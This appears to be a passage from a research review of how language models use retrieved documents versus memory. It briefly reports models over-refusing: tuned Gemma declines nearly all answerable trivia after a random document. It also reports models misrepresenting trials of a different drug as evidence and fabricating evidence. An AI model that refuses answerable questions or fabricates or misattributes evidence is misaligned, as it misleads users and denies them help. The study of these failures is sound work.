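The decline also occurred when the search succeeded. Hsia and colleagues looked separately at Natural Questions items for which the search had found a passage that annotators had marked as supporting the answer. When enough other passages were included with it, Claude Haiku and the Llama models still scored lower than they did with no passages, while GPT-3.5 and FLAN scored higher.

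When the search missed the right passage, most models did worse than with no documents, but the FLAN models still did better. When the five retrieved passages included one from the right Wikipedia page but not the right paragraph, the FLAN models averaged 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for Claude Haiku. Hsia and colleagues suggest that FLAN was better at using partial clues. FLAN also had the lowest accuracy without documents, so poor passages could not reduce it as much.

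The division between models is less certain because the FLAN models could accept only about 2,000 tokens and the program cut off the rest. Part of their plateau may therefore reflect passages they never received. Truncation cannot explain the plateau in GPT-3.5, which had room for 16,000 tokens.

The program also limited answers to 10 tokens, which penalises any model that starts with a phrase such as "Based on the context". If longer prompts make a model's answers wordier, its score falls even when it would have answered correctly given more tokens. This concern is realistic because a 15-token limit helped produce the apparent benefit of random documents in *The Power of Noise*.

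*On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) later found a higher peak, with answers improving steadily up to 15 snippets and then stagnating or getting worse. Different models did best on biomedical questions than on encyclopedic ones, so the best number of passages for a model on one subject may not be the best on another.

Cao and colleagues found more reassuring results in a May 2025 test of 11 models. Besides the no-degradation rate, they measured whether models did at least as well with more documents as with fewer, and whether document order changed the result. Most models scored above 80% for robustness. But gains on some questions came with losses on others, which a flat curve like GPT-3.5's can hide.

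Retrieved text can also disrupt an answer's format. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) tested retrieval on models that wrote artificial cancer records in a fixed format. Retrieval improved one model's output, had no measurable effect on another's and caused a third's to collapse. The paper suggests that a model with a weak grasp of the format may stop following it when it also has to incorporate retrieved material. This can happen even when the retrieved text isn't misleading, and a question-answering test that accepts free-form replies would miss it.

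### Position

To measure the effect of position, researchers move the useful passage within the prompt while keeping the other passages the same. Early studies found that models used passages at the beginning or end of a prompt better than those in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Mazuryk and colleagues also found, when they reproduced *The Power of Noise*, that accuracy was lowest when the useful passage was in the middle and highest when it was next to the question.

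The position of the useful passage also changed the effect of irrelevant text. Under the original settings, random documents raised Llama 2's accuracy when the useful passage was next to the question, but lowered it when the passage was in the middle or far away. An experiment that tests only one position could therefore find that random text helps or harms when neither is true in general. A single document on a similar topic that lacked the answer caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

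Some of the disagreement about document position comes from testing too few questions. Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, repeatedly drew question sets of different sizes and found that small sets can hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. For example, suppose that moving a passage changes whether the answer is right on 20% of questions, equally often for better and for worse. The true average effect is zero, but the measured effect would typically be off by about 6 percentage points with 50 questions and about 1.4 with 1,000.

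Gabín and colleagues then used question sets large enough to give stable trends. With real search results, the effects of the order and number of documents depended strongly on search quality and the model, and conclusions from idealised tests did not always hold. One likely reason is that many of those tests move a single useful passage among irrelevant ones, while real results may contain several useful and several misleading passages. Moving a useful passage to a better position then moves another passage to a worse one, and if that passage is misleading, both changes may help the model. A fixed rule such as "put the best passage last" therefore needs testing with the model and search system that will use it.

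### Evidence about the wrong drug

A model can accurately report a passage about a similar but different subject and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X works for a disease, and the search returns a trial of drug Y for the same disease. The model may present the trial's results as evidence about drug X. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) names this error for the way it gets past the usual checks. The citation is real and the figures match the document, so a program that only checks whether the documents support the claims detects no error.

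In a controlled test, 13 models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases under the conditions most likely to cause it. Models with extra medical training were not safer, with rates as high as 86.7%. Familiarity with medical language may make it easier to write a convincing answer from the wrong trial, but the rates alone cannot show that this is the cause.

To isolate the cause, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents. The misattributions disappeared, but the models did not start giving good answers or declining to answer. In the remaining failures, they made up evidence. Removing the confusing text therefore changed the type of error but not the underlying problem, which is that the models answered without evidence about the right drug.

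The error is less common in ordinary use than in the hardest test conditions, but it is not rare. In a deployed system, Caruzzo and colleagues found it in 7.8% of results across 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because less has been written about them and the search more often returns text about older, related drugs instead. The error seems fairly easy to detect with a targeted check. Checking whether the cited evidence concerned the drug in the question caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of the answers flagged were real errors.

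The same check should matter wherever a collection contains many similar items, such as software versions or companies with similar names. Some researchers also blame distraction for lower scores on laboratory-safety questions, and Pandey lists it among the possible reasons why small models fail questions they could answer without the added text. Knowing whether that text was irrelevant or described something similar to the right answer would help in choosing a remedy. Shortening the prompt reduces irrelevant text, but a system that keeps only the closest matches may still keep text about the similar item.

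### Searching for answers that do not exist

The studies above mostly use questions that have answers. When a question has none, the right response is to say so, and in these cases even a search that works well can do harm. Xie (not the Xie of the 2023 study of conflicts), Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Some unanswerable questions asked about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and wording.

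Nine models answered questions without a search tool, then with one that let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But it made models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions, either by declining to answer or by pointing out the problem with the question.

The average drop in correct abstention with search is misleading, because more than half of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly 60.8% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. The rate for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2's rose by half a point.

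For those eight models, search also added 12.6 points on answerable questions. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, search helps them overall unless more than about five in six questions have no answer. Hermes gained 19.2 points on answerable questions but lost 33.3 on unanswerable ones, so search helps it only if fewer than about 37% of questions have no answer. Both limits fall if an invented answer does more damage than a missing one, as it often would in medicine.

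The scoring of the largest group of questions, those that omit necessary information, is also debatable. Even without search, the models abstained on only 27.7% of these. A model that answers "Tbilisi" to the question about Georgia counts as having failed, though many users would be satisfied.

Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in abstention partly to the fact that people usually write down what they know and seldom mention that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions contained a sign that there was no answer. Six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them suggested there was none.

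This may also explain why *LABEL* found the opposite effect, where models declined to answer more often after reading a page that lacked the answer. A drug page that never mentions the requested fact contains nothing the model could use as an answer, whereas a search about the next World Cup returns plenty of material on football.

More searching can make the problem worse. When Xie and colleagues let the model o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse. They also blame longer reasoning, but the evidence for that is thin because correct abstention fell only from 46.6% to 45.4%, or about seven questions, between o4-mini's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

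Prompts that told the models they could abstain, gave examples of abstaining, or had them first judge whether a question was answerable raised correct abstention by 11.5 points on average. They lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Adding ten documents per question that signalled the lack of an answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suspect that the search often ranked these documents too low, or that the many ordinary documents outweighed them. The questions with such documents in the earlier comparison may also have been easier to recognise as unanswerable, in which case the documents helped less than that comparison suggested.

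## What makes one model lean on the document and another on its memory?

Developers usually build a model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It often begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to example requests from users. Some of these requests come with a document to answer from, and others don't.

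### Training with and without documents

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tested the effect of including documents in training. They took three base models and trained two copies of each on the same 29,000 examples, one with relevant documents and one without. After training, they gave both copies documents on 11 question sets. One of these, NQ Conflict, uses documents that contradict the real answer and counts the document's answer as correct.

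| Base model | All 11 sets, trained without documents | All 11 sets, trained with documents | NQ Conflict, trained without | NQ Conflict, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Training with documents raised the average score by 5.5 points and the NQ Conflict score by about 15, although it lowered the score in 5 of the 33 comparisons. If a real document were wrong, the same reliance on it would count as harm, and Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may also rely on incorrect or harmful text.

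The copies trained with documents answered knowledge questions from memory less well than the others. Their general language ability didn't suffer, since the two copies of Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4 and 68.2 on seven standard tests. To find out why memory suffered, Lee and colleagues trained further copies on false facts. Copies trained on the false facts without documents memorised them more strongly and forgot more of what they had known, probably because a model that can copy an answer from the prompt has less need to store it in its weights. In the break-even formula, training with documents therefore raises g and lowers k, and probably raises h when documents are wrong.

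Including documents in training is not enough to make a model rely on them. Lee and colleagues normally trained the model to predict only the answer. When they also trained it to predict the documents' own text, Llama 3.1 averaged 55.9% with documents at test time, less than the copy that had never trained with any. Lee and colleagues suspect that predicting the documents taught the model to memorize them instead of using them.

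A half-and-half mix of examples gave the most balanced single model. Keeping two models and choosing between them based on whether the prompt contained a document did slightly better, averaging 56.7% against 55.6% across tests with and without documents. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) examines whether training on longer texts also shifts a model from memory towards the prompt, which it describes as largely unstudied.

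### Different methods from one starting model

The training method also matters. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained one small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in nine ways. They tested it on questions it had answered correctly from memory, using prompts that contradicted those answers. Before the extra training, 55.8% of its clear-cut answers followed the prompt.

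Five of the nine recipes used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. They raised the rate at which models followed a document that contradicted their memory by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Yet the version rewarded for correct answers improved from an F1 of 0.442 to 0.563 on HotpotQA, so a model can get better at answering from documents without becoming much more likely to follow them over its memory. Training on example answers that mostly involved such conflicts raised the rate by 6.2 points, and DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised it by 8.7.

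DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4% on questions like those the model had trained on. That is more than four times the gain on the other test, so much of what the model learned may be specific to that kind of question. The recipes also differed in their data and amount of training, so the results don't show which method is better.

A developer's ordinary post-training can change a model even more. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with the instruction-tuned versions released by the same companies. The prompt contained a false fact, either as a single sentence (Lionel Messi plays basketball) or as a coherent passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often each model repeated the false fact.

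| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models resisted the bare claim far better but resisted a well-written falsehood hardly any better. They could also reject a true update because it was too brief.

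### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

To explain these differences, researchers look at how a model processes its prompt. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer updates them by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

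The feed-forward part works on each token separately and seems to supply much of the stored knowledge. Attention consists of many small units called heads, each of which assigns a weight to every earlier token and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, has 1,200 heads. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the prompt's final token to choose the first token of its answer.

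In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced what happens when a prompt says the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. They blocked attention between chosen tokens at different layers and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Information about the question reached the final token first. In later layers, some attention heads ("memory heads") brought in the remembered answer, Paris, while others ("context heads") copied Rome from the prompt.

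They also tested switching off the heads that favoured the unwanted answer. On questions about capitals, switching off the heads that favoured the prompt raised the average use of memory in eight older models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the heads that favoured memory raised the use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. If each head had a fixed role, a developer could use this method to set how much a model relies on documents.

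### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that attention heads' roles can change. In Gemma-2b, they ranked heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of a false answer that the prompt stated in a single sentence. They then tested the top four heads with prompts that made the same claim in a coherent passage.

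| Head switched off | Change with one sentence | Change with a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect when the false claim came with supporting text. A head works on hidden states that earlier layers have changed, so its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. A repair tuned on short contradictions could therefore make the model worse on the longer documents a search returns.

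Combining repairs is also unreliable. With the coherent passage, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing each of the ten had helped individually.

Li and colleagues propose a method that uses only heads whose effect has the same sign in every type of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again with scaled copies of those outputs added. The method beat earlier ones in most of their tests, but it depends on the chosen types of conflict covering the conflicts the model will encounter. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a reason for caution, as it found heads that affected the output but whose supposed role did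 not carry over from one prompt to another.

Heads may also contribute to distraction. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) used prompts that contained no conflict to identify a group it calls entrainment heads. It also criticises the earlier work for studying each head in isolation, even though heads can interact.

### Post-training changes the strength of existing heads

Pandere and colleagues found that instruction tuning mostly doesn't create new heads for handling conflicts. Eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Switching off the five strongest context heads lowered the base models' rate of following the false sentence by 31 to 83 points, while switching off random heads in the same layers barely changed it. In the tuned models the rate fell by only 10 to 34 points, probably because they followed the false sentence less to begin with.

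Gupta and Gupta reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Using the model before any of their extra training, they averaged the hidden states at one layer for questions where it followed the prompt, and subtracted the average for questions where it followed its memory. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that can be added to the hidden state. Adding it at a moderate strength to the same model raised the rate of following the prompt from 46.7% to 56.9%, about a third of the way to the DPO version's 75.9%. Random patterns of the same size had no effect. Subtracting the direction from the DPO version's hidden states removed most of its gain.

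Two models with nearly the same internal parts can treat a document very differently because training has changed how strongly those parts act. Pandere and colleagues infer that repairs developed on a base model should also work on its tuned version. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by transferring a repair, and a transferred repair could fail if heads switch roles between prompts.

### How passages move the hidden state

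Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied larger models (Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B). They compared the hidden state of the prompt's final token with and without a document. They found that random documents changed this state a lot and relevant ones changed it little. When the change was large, the instruction-tuned models tended to decline to answer.

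In base models the large shift mostly disappeared. The table shows Gemma's results on trivia questions that it could answer without a document.

| Document | Base: right | Base: declined | Tuned: right | Tuned: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| On topic but unhelpful | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

The random document made the tuned model decline to answer almost every trivia question it could otherwise answer correctly. The other two tuned models still answered more than a third of such questions correctly, so the effect varies a lot between models. Tuned models are also more likely to follow the prompt, so a different instruction about missing evidence might prevent many of the refusals.

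Yeh and Li interpret the small shift that relevant documents cause in the hidden state as a sign that these documents mostly confirm what the model knows, and often have too little influence when it doesn't know the answer. The second claim is doubtful, because with relevant documents, tuned Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the trivia questions it had got wrong without them. A small shift can evidently change the answer, and the large shifts may mainly reflect the switch from answering to declining.

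The same problem affects one of Lee and colleagues' measurements. They compared hidden states with and without a document and found an average similarity of 0.83 in the copy trained without documents and 0.55 in the copy trained with them. They take low similarity as evidence that the model is using the document, but in Yeh and Li's results it usually accompanied a refusal. The size of the shift shows that the document affected the processing, but not that the model used its content. Lee and colleagues' attention measurements are more specific. The document received the most attention for 60.6% of the answer's tokens in the copy trained with documents, against 23.6% in the other.

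Yeh and Li's comparison of layers helps explain why related but useless passages are so harmful. In Llama4, random documents produced clearly different hidden states by layer 23. The hidden states for relevant passages and for misleading ones on the same topic began to separate only around layer 35, and never did so completely.

### Is reliance on memory a stable trait?

These explanations would be most useful if a model had a lasting tendency to rely on either documents or memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this on 31 open models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a false fact, such as the wrong capital of a country, and then asked about it.

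Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This is probably in large part because they know more. Small models could name almost none of the book authors in the test even without a conflict, so they had almost no remembered answers to give. The correlation was about 0.8 for authors, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models knew.

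Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The Qwen3 result is the opposite of what Pandere and colleagues found for Qwen-2.5-3B.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of that disagreement. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered answer when asked "What is the capital of [country]?" When the prompt ended with the unfinished statement "The capital of [country] is", it favoured the remembered answer 71% of the time, rising to 95% when that statement began with "Of course". Pandere and colleagues used unfinished statements, while Fouilhé and colleagues used a question for their main test on capitals. Neither study used the chat format in which tuned models normally receive requests.

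Text unrelated to the question also changed how often models followed a false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one Pythia model went from following the statement 29% of the time to 93%, while a Ministral-3 model followed it 38.8 percentage points less often. By contrast, a coherent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models follow it more often.

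Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and prompt is not a stable property of a model. That fits the nine-model experiment, in which the choice of model made very little difference overall, but each model's reactions varied greatly from question to question. Training does shift the balance, but a measurement with one wording may not hold for another.

Researchers need access to the weights to study a model's internals, so these studies also use only open models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The same causes may not explain the differences between the leading commercial systems. Switching off a head, like the causal tests on expiry dates, shows what matters in one model on certain prompts, but not which training choice made it matter. Lee and colleagues come closest to isolating one such choice. Comparing a released base model with its tuned version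 does not isolate one, because the two differ in everything the developer did in between. Most of the conflicts tested are also artificial. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that such tests exaggerate the importance of conflicts, which are rare in text that real searches return.

### Editing facts changes how a model treats documents

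Knowledge editing allows a more direct comparison, because the original and edited models differ only in the edits. It changes selected facts in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts that the edits had not touched. For each passage that contradicted the model's memory, Anand measured a margin:

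margin = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A large positive margin means the model strongly favours the passage, and a large negative margin means it strongly favours its memory. Ideally, the model is right most often when the margin is large in either direction, so that a system could accept those answers and check the rest. Anand therefore ranked the decisions from largest margin to smallest and averaged the error rate as the model answered more and more of them. The last column of the table shows how much that average rose.

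| Version | Score on MMLU exam questions | Perplexity | Spread of margins | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.75% | 9.8 | 100% | 0 |
| Random changes to the weights | 62.50% | 9.9 | 98% | 0.005 |
| Edited with LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 64% | 0.107 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 62% | 0.102 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while MEMIT calculates changes to existing ones. The LoRA version scored exactly the same as the original model on the exam, but its margins were much less reliable for predicting whether its answers were right. In a test where every search returned a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. Real searches would rarely return so much conflicting text.

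LoRA left the exam score unchanged but damaged the model in other ways, tripling its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Random changes severe enough to raise perplexity to 26 increased the error by 0.088, not far below LoRA's 0.107, though they also cut the exam score to 37.25%. General damage is a less convincing explanation for MEMIT, which caused almost as much harm with little change in perplexity.

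After LoRA the model typically favoured its memory more, whereas after MEMIT it favoured the passage more, so an average rate of following documents could miss what the two edited versions have in common. The order of the edits can also matter. When Anand applied the same 1,000 edits to Mistral-7B with LoRA in three different orders, error rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149.

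## Can a grounding method be evaluated separately from the model?

Anyone choosing a search system, a prompt or a training recipe would like to know whether it works in general. Many developers already assume that the answer doesn't depend on the model. Fan and colleagues point out, for example, that most ranking systems order documents the same way whichever model will read them. If the assumption is wrong, a developer can't test a grounding method once and keep it through every change of model, because the result may not hold for the next one.

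A simple equation makes the question precise. For model m and method t:

score(m, t) = average + model effect + method effect + interaction + noise

The terms have the same meaning as in the variance decomposition of the nine-model experiment, except that methods replace questions. The method effect is what the method adds on average across models, and the interaction is what is specific to one pairing of model and method. A general conclusion about the method is safe if the interaction is small, and sometimes even if it is large.

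### A smaller benefit or a reversed one

The invented scores below show two methods, each tested on the same two models.

| Method | Model A, without | Model A, with | Model B, without | Model B, with | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 70% | 60% | 64% | +20 | +4 |
| Y | 50% | 60% | 60% | 54% | +10 | −6 |

With either method, model A gains 16 points more than model B, so the interaction is equally large. Method X helps both models, so the advice to use it holds for both. Method Y helps one model and harms the other, and its average gain of 2 points describes neither. Because a statistically significant interaction can occur in both cases, evaluators still have to look at the gain for each model.

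Differences in the size of a method's effect can also come from the choice of scale. A method that corrects half of a model's errors and introduces no new ones adds 30 points to a model that scores 40%, but only 5 points to one that scores 90%. This interaction is large in points but disappears when the effect is measured as the share of errors corrected. Changing the scale cannot, however, turn model B's loss with method Y into a gain.

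Choosing the best method is harder than deciding whether one method helps. Suppose one method adds 10 points to model A and 4 to model B, while another adds 6 to A and 8 to B. Both methods help both models, but which one is better depends on the model.

The nine-model experiment fits the milder pattern. Zhou found an average gain for every model, even though the interaction between model and question was large (29.8% of the variance) and attempts to predict which evidence choices would transfer failed.

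### What can be measured without the model?

Some properties of a grounding method are the same whichever model reads the documents. A developer can measure search recall, the share of questions for which the search finds the necessary passage, and check the documents' accuracy, date and source. But measuring the method's effect on answers requires a model to produce them. Some methods can't even run without a model, such as the confidence-based remedy in *ClashEval*, which compares the model's own probabilities.

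Confusing the two kinds of measurement can make a method look much better than it is. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) compares evidence from two search systems, DCUF and UnifEE, on 7,890 claims from the fact-checking benchmark FEVEROUS, using four trained versions of a small language model. The benchmark's strict score gives credit for a claim only if the model's verdict is correct and the submitted evidence includes a complete set approved by annotators. Switching from DCUF to UnifEE raised the strict score by 9.61 points but verdict accuracy by only 1.96 points.

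To find out where the rest came from, they saved the verdicts and scored them with each system's evidence in turn.

| Evidence the model read | Score with DCUF's evidence submitted | Score with UnifEE's evidence submitted |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE | 32.94 | 42.02 |

Swapping only the submitted evidence added 7.92 points in the first row and 9.08 in the second, so most of the improvement would have appeared even if the model had never received the new evidence. UnifEE was the better search system, since it found complete evidence for 55.07% of claims, compared with 43.22% for DCUF. But a reader who saw only the strict score could easily conclude that the verdicts had improved by nearly ten points.

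A stronger model might have used UnifEE's evidence better. Chen and Li trained all four versions on evidence from DCUF and limited the input to 512 tokens, and none of the versions classified the evidence as insufficient. The scoring method is useful despite these limits because it reuses saved answers instead of running the model again.

There is the same gap between a document's provenance and its effect. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree (a different Zhang from those in the earlier studies of useful passages). One source was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Models had to say which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which account they accepted. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured, in percentage points, how far the choices moved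 towards the newly reliable source.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

All five models could tell which source was more reliable, but that information determined every choice GPT-6 Sol made and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. The scenarios had no right answer, so the table shows how much the information influenced the models' choices, not how accurate they were. Still, a developer who labelled every document with its source's track record might change one model's behaviour and have no effect on another's.

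### Evidence that the verdict depends on the model

The clearest reversal comes from a comparison of techniques meant to improve how models use evidence. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on up to nine models. One was further training, one was choosing the best of twelve prompts, and one made the model check whether a passage was relevant and whether its own answer followed from the passage. Two switched off attention heads, and two adjusted next-token probabilities. The passages supported the right answer, contradicted the right answer or the model's memory, or were irrelevant.

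No technique was best overall. Those that helped with one kind of passage usually did worse with another. On the two more realistic question sets, the average change across models and passages was close to zero. An average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions, as it did for further training. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions passages and questions before and after the same training recipe.

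| Qwen2.5 size | Base model, before | Base model, after | Instruction-tuned, before | Instruction-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.6% | 42.5% | 41.2% | 28.8% |
| 7B | 42.6% | 48.6% | 47.8% | 34.4% |
| 32B | 48.7% | 51.9% | 54.2% | 43.2% |

The recipe helped all three base models and harmed all three instruction-tuned ones, regardless of size. With 4,945 test items, the choice of questions can't explain differences this large. The base models probably still had to learn how to answer questions from a passage, while the tuned models could already do it and lost some of that skill. The tuned 7B model's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 59.6% even when the passage supported the right answer. However, another base model, Pythia, lost 2 points.

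Whether the training helped or hurt also depended on the task and the measure. DRUID, another part of the benchmark, asks whether real claims are true and supplies evidence from the internet. The same recipe raised the three tuned models' accuracy on DRUID by 10.6 to 24.5 points, but their verdicts matched what the evidence supported 13.4 to 20.9 points less often. Much of DRUID's evidence is too weak for a verdict, so the models were probably guessing in cases where they had previously declined to answer, and often guessing correctly.

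Artificial tests made several techniques look better than they were. In CounterFact, the simplest part of the benchmark, the context is a single sentence stating a false fact, and following that sentence counts as successfully using the context. A better prompt raised the tuned 7B model's success rate from 25.9% to 98.6% on CounterFact, but only from 65.0% to 66.7% on contradictory passages from Natural Questions. Hagström and colleagues suggest this is because the default CounterFact prompt had no instructions or examples, whereas the other default prompts had both. Some techniques may therefore have only compensated for a poor prompt, in which case they would add little to a good one.

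Memory systems, which save notes from earlier steps of a task and retrieve them for later ones, provide a milder example. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 40 shopping tasks, each with six linked steps. The researchers ran every combination three times and measured the share of steps each model completed, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

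| Model | Share completed without memory | Gain with Mem0 | Gain with Hindsight | Gain with Acontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.178 | +0.165 | +0.125 | +0.026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.306 | +0.072 | +0.069 | +0.039 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.229 | −0.001 | +0.026 | +0.004 |

Mem0 nearly doubled GPT-5.5's progress, but no system reliably helped Gemini. Room for improvement doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini started well below Claude and gained less. The interaction between model and memory system was statistically significant, but not when Waseem and colleagues left out GPT-5.5, so it mostly reflects GPT-5.5's unusually large gains. The table doesn't show that memory harms any model.

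Memory may still be useful to Gemini, even though the results show no reliable gain. If Gemini's results varied between tasks as much as Claude's did with Mem0, the margin of error on its gains would be about ±0.05, so Hindsight could help Gemini about as much as it helped Claude. The large gain for GPT-5.5 with Hindsight also has a technical problem, because the software fell back on a simpler search at least once in every run.

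The amount of retrieved material did not predict these gains well. Acontext retrieved the most records per run, 14.7 on average against 11.4 for Mem0, but the models used only an estimated 15% of them, compared with 84% of Mem0's when its retrieval worked. Even with the best systems, at most 2.5% of the combinations of task and model had a fully successful run in three attempts.

Two versions from the same model family can also respond differently. In another experiment, Zhang, Jiang and Lu added different kinds of text to their scenarios and measured how much the order of the reports affected a model's choice. Ideally, this order effect would be zero. The last row of the table is derived from the changes they report.

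| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 points | 26.7 points |
| Irrelevant text of matching length | 16.0 points | 11.7 points |
| The key facts restated in prose | 6.6 points | 3.3 points |
| The same facts organised by source | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |

Organising the facts reduced the effect by a further 4.5 points in Qwen3.5-27B, which was statistically significant, and by 1.1 points in its successor, which was not. This difference is weak evidence that organisation works differently in the two models, because restating the facts had already reduced the effect in the newer model to only 3.3 points. After the facts were organised, the remaining effect was almost the same in both models.

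Results from the smaller Qwen3.5-9B are much stronger evidence that method and model interact. Restating the facts lowered the order effect by 35.2 and 23.4 points in the two larger models but raised it by 9.7 points in the 9B model. An explicit rule for weighing evidence increased the larger models' response to the sources' track records by 39.2 and 47.2 points but barely changed the 9B model's response. When a trusted record settled the disagreement, all three models answered correctly every time under every condition. The method's effect therefore depended on the model only when the evidence did not settle the answer.

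Size can matter for ordinary retrieval too. On healthcare exam questions, *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) found that larger models handled retrieved passages best, while smaller ones tended to do worse when the passages were noisy or barely relevant. The larger models also scored highest without documents, which would normally leave them the least to gain from retrieval, but their ability to ignore bad passages seems to have mattered more in this case.

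### Evidence that a method can work for every model

Other comparisons found more agreement. In software-engineering tasks, *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that every model it tested did better with one, three or five retrieved items than with none. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared a fixed search procedure with one in which the model decides what to do at each stage, and found that a stronger model improved both in much the same way. But part of that comparison used a judge model to pick the better of two answers, and its choices matched people's only 65.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

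The most striking agreement comes from *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, September 2026), which gave models a sales call transcript and asked whether the company should pursue the deal. In 31 of the 100 calls, the sales representative said the order fitted the customer's budget or deadline when the company's records showed otherwise. In one illustrative case, a customer with $4,000 to spend wants nine units within a day. The representative says this is fine, but the units cost $5,399.91 and an order of that size takes three days to install.

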